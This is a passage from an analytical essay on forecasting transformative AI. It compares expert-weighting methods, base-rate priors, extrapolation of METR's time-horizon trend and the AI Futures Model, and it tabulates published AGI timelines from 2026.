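The same choice arises with a single probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging the logits gives 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The essay argues for the second method when someone trusts both experts equally and can't tell which is right. The gap is much larger for the two groups who argued about AI catastrophe after the 2022 tournament, whose estimates were 25% and 0.1%. Averaging those probabilities gives 12.6%,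 but averaging the logits gives 1.8%.

### Cooke's classical model

All these methods can give some people more weight than others. Roger Cooke's "classical model" bases the weights on a test. Before experts estimate the quantities that matter, they answer seed questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert typically gives three values, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

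These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let $p_i$ be those expected shares, $s_i$ the shares that actually fall in each interval, and $N$ the number of questions. The mismatch is

$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score, which Cooke calls "statistical accuracy", is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert scores 0.68 if, over ten questions, one answer falls below her range, four fall in the lower middle interval and five in the upper middle. A colleague scores 0.002 if his ranges are so narrow that three answers fall below them and three above.

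The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a spread-out reference distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Even with twice the information score and no cutoff, the overconfident colleague would get only about 0.5% of the weight.

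According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), analysts have used the classical model to estimate how ice sheets behave and to help guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate.

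Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights help on questions that weren't used to calculate them. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested the weighted pool on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted pool had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

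On the held-out questions, the weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its calibration score was about 25% lower. Its overall advantage therefore came from narrower distributions. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but equal weights might be safer for a funder whose main worry is overconfidence.

Critics have also questioned how large the benefit is. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue of testing on new questions, found that performance weights did better in nine of fourteen earlier studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not when they looked at 40. These critics removed one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair to the model. In their example, two experts put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and they deserve equal weight after equal numbers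 of heads and tails. Removing one tail itself makes the prediction worse, because it gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight and lowers the pool's probability for the missing tail from 50% to 32%.

That reply is convincing about the one-question test, but all of this evidence comes from using experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions for which they needed experts. For transformative AI, the seed questions would have to be about things like next year's benchmark scores. People who expect human-level machines by 2030 do about as well on those questions as people who expect them later, so the weights would do little to help us choose between the two groups.

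### Reciprocal scoring

Someone forecasting events in 2100 can't expect to be scored soon enough for the score to motivate her. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts instead. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into separate teams, and each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard to find the right answer, her best strategy is to do the same. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about human extinction.

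In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. People in the first could win a prize for accuracy, those in the second could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and those in the third got no score. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 in the group with no score, so rewarding people for matching good forecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy.

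This is good evidence about people's best guesses but not about their ranges. To score the ranges, Karger and colleagues added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five points a participant gave, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on that measure. But the measure favours people who put all five points on their best guess, so it can't show whether their ranges were too narrow.

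A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 with no change of policy, and about 379,000 people died. That death toll was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so the miss wasn't remarkable. The miss for 2021 was large, because they forecast about 110,000 deaths and about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. We can't check the ranking of policies in the same way, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

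Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding what they know. A participant in 2022 who privately gave AI a 30% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, but expected the other team to say 2%, would have scored better by saying 2%. Karger and colleagues hope that large teams will reduce this problem. If each member of a team of fifty has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But this calculation assumes that members find facts independently, so it doesn't apply to a way of thinking that they all share. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model also assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the nineteen respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was small.

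### What transformative AI lacks

Correcting a forecast based on the forecaster's past errors requires similar questions whose answers are now known. In AI, there are many such questions about benchmark scores a year or so ahead, and a forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated those scores should raise her next estimate. We lack a set of probability forecasts, made decades ahead, about whether technologies would transform the economy, with outcomes we can now check. A correction learned from benchmarks may not even apply to forecasts of AI's practical usefulness.

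A correction also works only if forecasts keep missing in the same direction, and outside benchmarks and mathematics they haven't. The *AI 2027* team first expected too much progress and then too little, so correcting for the first error would have made the second one worse.

Finally, the causes of progress would have to stay the same, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. If AI systems take over most AI research, progress could speed up in a way that past forecasts have never been tested against. A shortage of chips or a government ban could slow it just as abruptly. More data from the 2020s would make the estimate of *a* more precise, but it wouldn't show that the estimate still applied after such a change.

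Even without a trustworthy value of *a*, we can check how much a decision depends on it. With *a* = 0.5, the sceptics' 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 becomes 3%, and the other group's 25% becomes 37%. A funder needs to know how overconfident the sceptics are only if it would make different grants at 0.1% and at 3%, and in that case the sceptics' record on shorter-term questions can't settle the matter.

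## Can base rates and trends replace expert judgement?

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. He asked his colleagues when they would finish, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced of them how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

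The colleague had known this record all along but hadn't used it in his own estimate. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to distinguish two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view starts from the details of a project and imagines how the work will go, while one taking the outside view starts from how similar projects turned out.

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases and uses the spread of their outcomes as the starting estimate for the new case. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, supplied some of the best data for it. He and his colleagues compared the budgets and final costs of 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had gone over budget, by an average of 45% for rail and 20% for roads. British guidance based on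 his data let planners allow for overruns without knowing what caused them. It told them to add 40% to a rail budget for a 50% chance of staying within it, or 57% for an 80% chance.

### Which class does transformative AI belong to?

Transformative AI fits many reference classes, which give very different answers, whereas a new railway has one obvious class with plenty of members. There have been about two changes on the scale of farming or the industrial revolution in 12,000 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.2% per decade. For things AI researchers said were twenty years away, the record is poor for human-level AI but very good for test scores since 2022. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* cites a projection based on the past growth of the world economy, in which the economy starts to grow by more than 30% a year between 2043 and 2065.

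There is no neutral way to choose among these reference classes. Someone who thinks of AI as one more technology will pick a class with slow effects, while someone who thinks of it as a replacement for human labour will pick one with fast effects. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from this choice, before either has counted any cases.

A well-chosen base rate can also stop working. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems, which were set in 2000. That is one solution in about 155 problem-years, where a problem-year is one problem open for one year. At that rate, the chance of two or more of the other six being solved in 2026 was less than one in a thousand. AI solved two that year. The base rate had been calculated correctly, but from the record of human mathematicians.

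### Counting the years without success

Tom Davidson tried to get a starting estimate in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely people are to build human-level AI in the next ten years if we know only that they have been trying since 1956 and haven't succeeded.

The calculation needs one assumption, the chance *f* of success in the first year. Each failure then lowers the chance for the following year a little. If *f* is 1/300, the chance is 1/301 in the second year, 1/302 in the third, and 1/370 after seventy failures. The chance of ten more failures is

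$$\frac{369}{370}\times\frac{370}{371}\times\dots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{369}{379},$$

because everything in between cancels. That leaves 10/379, or about 2.6%, for success. In general, after *n* years without success, the chance of success within *m* more years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1/f-1}.$$

Here is how the result depends on *f*, counting from 2026 with *n* = 70:

| First-year chance *f* | Within ten years | By 2100 |
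|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 6% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who knows nothing about the problem. It is a bad choice here because it implies that researchers in 1956 should have given themselves a 91% chance of success within ten years. It is also very sensitive to the starting date. If we date serious attempts from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the ten-year figure rises from 12% to 40%. With *f* = 1/300, the same change raises it only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Davidson judged values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100 reasonable by comparison with other ambitious research goals, which is why he called his priors "semi-informative".

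Years may be the wrong thing to count, since researchers attempt far more in a year now than in 1960. Suppose, in round numbers, that the computing power behind the largest AI systems doubled every two years until 2010 and has doubled every six months since. We can count each 41% increase, a year's growth at the older pace, as one attempt. Then there were 54 attempts before 2010 and 64 since, and there will be 40 in the next ten years if the current pace continues. With *f* = 1/300 again, the chance of success is 40/457, or 8.8%, more than three times the figure from counting years. If growth fell back to the older pace, the chance would be 2.3%. This version of the base rate therefore depends on a forecast of computing power.

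Davidson combined several ways of counting. His central estimates, as Karnofsky reports them, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

The main weakness of the method is that it leaves out recent progress. The formula uses one fact about each past year, that human-level AI didn't arrive, so 2026 counts for no more than 1975. Adding the missing evidence is easy in principle. Suppose that the AI progress of 2026 was twenty times as likely if success is less than ten years away as it would be if success is further off. The odds of success within ten years then rise from 10:369 to 200:369, and the probability from 2.6% to 35%. Starting from *f* = 1/1,000, the result would be 16%. The initial guess still matters, but the factor of twenty matters more, and it is also a guess of the kind the method was meant to avoid.

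Davidson now gives recent evidence a lot of weight. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), he said he had updated strongly towards shorter timelines because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used more information about AI itself. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model as large as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Karnofsky summarized the result as about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median estimate from 2050 to 2040, and the report is now mainly of historical interest. She has since joined METR, whose measurements have largely replaced the report in arguments about when transformative AI will arrive.

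### Extending the time-horizon trend

Extrapolation has a decent record on short-range questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual participants did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. For AI, forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon.

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having AI models attempt the same tasks. Each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling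 about every 3.6 months.

METR (2026) explained in January that the hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would take to do a task, and that the model itself usually takes much less time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours.

To get a date from the trend, one has to choose a horizon at which something important happens and a rate of doubling. These are the dates if we start from 27 hours in late November 2026:

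| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | March 2029 | June 2031 |

Measurement errors have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the dates move by one doubling time, which is less than four months. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, equivalent to about five weeks of progress at the current pace. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling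 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

The choice of period has a larger effect. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. A forecaster who fits one line to the whole history will underestimate progress if the recent pace lasts, while one who uses only the last year will overestimate it if that pace was a temporary burst. Benjamin Todd chose the slower line in March 2025 and has since found that his figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were too low.

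Cotra had the same trouble in January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the model's score had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to measure it well. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though it comes from harder tasks and is only loosely comparable. Her January forecast may have been better than she thought in March.

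The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of period. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's. Horizons on the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, equivalent to about twenty months of progress at the current pace.

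That calculation assumes that horizons on all kinds of task grow at the same rate, which they may not. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, internal horizons would trail the projections by only about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the lag may be growing. This would fit the wider record, in which AI has met optimists' expectations on tests more often than in practical use.

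### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend at a constant rate leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, which could greatly change the forecast. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built the AI Futures Model to account for this possibility.

The model tracks "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding at AI companies, until it reaches a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both changes make software improve faster, which increases effective compute further. Each uncertain quantity in the model has a probability distribution, and the forecasts come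 from the spread of results across many simulations.

The first version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder milestone requires. Lifland and colleagues admit this was a weak basis, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

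The second alternative has a simple version. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, thought in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the *extra* speed doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028. The current speed-up is disputed, and changing that number alone can move the date by 20 months. Starting from METR's top estimate of 1.2 times gives May 2029, while starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported gives September 2027.

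The model's history shows how easily such inputs change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced it, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later they moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier, using the same equations but changing their judgement about the inputs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that they had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him.

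By August, all three ways of setting the milestone gave similar dates. The authors took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust, but the model failed less than three months later.

### The miss of November 2026

The new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

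The analysis covered both wrong parameters and flaws in the model's structure, but it was presented as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One leading candidate explanation involves coding systems that are close to the Automated Coder milestone but haven't reached it. Another possible explanation involves research taste. In the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, AI had typically reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

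They then made new forecasts using only the simulated histories that matched, which moved their dates much earlier. This is the right way to update a model that is basically sound. But the new forecasts rely on a small share of the simulations, which were unlikely under the original model, and they depend on which facts the histories have to match. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later again.

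There is little public evidence for the 1.7 estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share of that is 80%, the part due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times, and at 1.2 the model's forecast would have been nearly right.

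The 80% figure is also disputed. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If the share were exactly half, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.4 times. Tadepalli also distrusts staff's reports of their own productivity. In an informal poll at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12 times. On the assumptions in his *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), even a speed-up of 7 times would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for the latest AI, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that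 this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in their work.

Another objection is that progress may have sped up without continuing to accelerate. The blogger nostalgebraist points out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The data so far fit two explanations. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-off gain a year later, in which case we should extend a steeper straight line, or it could be the start of a feedback loop, in which case the line should curve upwards. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), finds that the naive extrapolation in the second case implies superintelligence within a year.

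A model's forecast can depend heavily on something nobody has measured. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Model that splits research taste into two skills: predicting which small experiments will work at a large scale, and telling whether a better score reflects a real improvement. The second is much harder to train because it is hard to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the variant predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill one-sixth as fast as the first, the predicted date is February 2029.

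### Allowing for a faulty argument

A forecast from a base rate, a trend or a model is only as good as the argument behind it, and the stated probability usually leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the event and *A* the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(X\mid\text{not }A).$$

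The argument itself supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of the event if the argument is sound.

Their main example was the safety of particle colliders. Suppose physicists argue that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times the physicists' own figure. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't help much, because the error may be in the theory or in how the model applies it. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly contribute to the explosion.

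The same correction affects confident AI forecasts on both sides. Suppose one person relies on the base rate of 2.6% for the next ten years, and another has a model that gives 95%. Each should allow, say, a 30% chance that the argument is unsound, and would in that case put the probability at 40%. The first person's forecast becomes

$$0.7\times0.026+0.3\times0.4=0.138,$$

or about 14%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the base rate is misleading. The second person's forecast falls to about 79%. They still disagree, but neither can now treat the other's view as negligible.

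The formula also shows how much the November miss should reduce our trust in the AI Futures Model. Someone in August might have given a 30% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 20% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times if it was. With a 4% chance of that speed-up if the model was sound, their combined forecast would have been 8.8%, of which 6 points came from the case where the model was badly wrong. If the speed-up really happened, the chance that the model was badly wrong rises from 30% to 6/8.8, or 68%. Accepting METR's estimate at face value therefore gives someone the best reason to doubt the model's dates, even though it also gives them the best reason to expect transformative AI soon.

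Choosing *P*(*X* | not *A*) is the hard part. Nobody can calculate it from the original argument, so it has to come from expert judgement or from a method that doesn't share the argument's assumptions. Someone who relies on Davidson's base rate could use a forecast from the time-horizon trend, and someone who relies on the trend could use the median of an expert panel. For a forecast of 0.1% or 99.9%, this estimate will usually matter more than anything in the original argument.

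## How wide should a forecast of transformative AI be today?

Published forecasts of advanced AI now range from next year to the second half of the century. Many of the later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which was asked in April and May 2026 when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

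Forecasters on Metaculus define AGI differently, with four conditions that include robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives their figures for February 2026. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned (if it had goals its makers didn't intend) and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

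The earliest dates come from forecasts reported in the autumn. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports a forecast by his co-founder for "Minimal AGI", which sounds like a lower bar. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

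| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
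| Ord | First half of 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

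"Decades away" is therefore one position among several. The panel's median of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it covers only the futures in which the milestone arrives before 2100. The median expert thought it 25% likely by 2039 in those futures and 75% likely by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is nearer 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to different questions needn't come from the same people.)

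Lifland and colleagues' date for the superhuman researcher is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A restriction on release needn't slow research, but a forecast that allowed for government action would have to be somewhat later.

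We are comparing experts' views from the spring with other people's views from the autumn, which probably exaggerates the gap between them. Only the November forecasts came after METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration, and only Legg's came after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's last survey with published results, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, closed on 7 July, and its highlights give no new date for AGI.

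It is hard to say by how much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. If the panel's experts moved their forecasts by the same year or two, they would still expect AGI around the middle of the century. Their views had changed little before the autumn. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

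One of the panel's shorter-range answers suggests it expected progress to slow. At the time of the spring survey, the best AI system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. Even if that horizon doubled only every seven months, the older and slower pace, it would reach eight hours by about September 2027. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

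### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the walk through it, but once they are climbing they can't say at which step they entered it. Some forecasters don't even say what they mean by AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this year's State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, readers can't tell how he will grade this one.

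80,000 Hours considers even the detailed Metaculus definition too strict in one way and too loose in another. It requires robotic skills, so AI might do most office work years before meeting it. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

But different definitions can't explain most of the disagreement. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as capable as the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's milestone also requires that the system be on sale at a reasonable price and that most panelists agree it qualifies, which might add a few years but probably not decades.

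Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by about 2047. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and shortened many people's timelines, but it is unlikely to explain the whole seventeen-year difference.

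Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may also be an imperfect guide to when AI will transform society. On Silver's scale, the panel's experts gave an average chance of 24% that AI would rank with agriculture by 2040, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's other answers imply. Part of the difference may be statistical, because a few very high estimates can raise an average without raising the median. But the answers are also consistent if AI can transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, a possibility that Karnofsky's looser definition of transformative AI was meant to allow.

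### Asking experts what other experts will say

The institute asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. A vote gives the institute an outcome to score, which is useful when people might argue for years about whether a milestone has been reached. But the panel may not agree until some time after AGI arrives. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040.

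An earlier question of this kind, which the institute asked in 2025, caused more trouble. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. AI would be merely a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and would match or surpass the best humans in the rapid one. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

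Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she will win the election. To get from one to the other, we need to know how reliably the panel would recognise rapid progress. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would pick that scenario if it happened, and *b* the share who would pick it if it didn't. The expected share is

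$$s = pa+(1-p)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

If the panel never makes a mistake, an expected share of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. If 10% of panelists would be wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the chance is 16%, and if 20% would be, it is 5%. The chance can also be higher than the share. It is 33% if 30% of panelists would miss rapid progress but none would see it mistakenly.

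Even this assumes that everyone answered the question as worded, and one superforecaster later admitted that he hadn't. The institute corrected its text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress was rapid. It defended the format by saying that forecasts of a vote can be scored and that it trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member.

Critics also complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. The institute replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. That is fair, but a respondent who sees this scenario labeled "slow" may well start to treat it as the minimum.

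The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because panelists gave an actual probability, although it is still the probability of a vote.

### Ord's argument for a broad forecast

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that intelligent, well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow range of dates must believe that people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. His second reason is that many of the well-informed people have wide ranges themselves, including some known for early dates.

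Ord's main example is a forecast by Kokotajlo, in which the most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A distribution with a long tail of late dates often has a most likely year well before its median, which is why Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a clarifying note to *AI 2027*.

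Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

The second reason is weaker now than when Ord gave it, because Kokotajlo has moved back. He and his co-authors now give 35% to 65% to AI of that kind before 2028. Their forecasts may still have a long tail of later dates, but much more of the probability falls within a single year. The first reason depends on whether the people who disagree deserve similar trust, not on how wide anyone's range is.

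Company leaders and superforecasters probably don't deserve equal trust. In Todd's comparison, the leaders had a better recent record. They also see unreleased systems, though they have a financial interest in impressing investors. But forecasters who expect transformative AI early and those who expect it late predicted the 2025 benchmark results equally well, so a good recent record is weak evidence of who is right about 2040.

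The table below shows how much the weights matter. It treats three forecasts as if they were about the same milestone, which is a simplification. The panel's last two figures and Ord's middle one come from their stated forecasts, and 50% is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range. The other forecast figures are our guesses at what each forecaster would say. The averages are linear pools.

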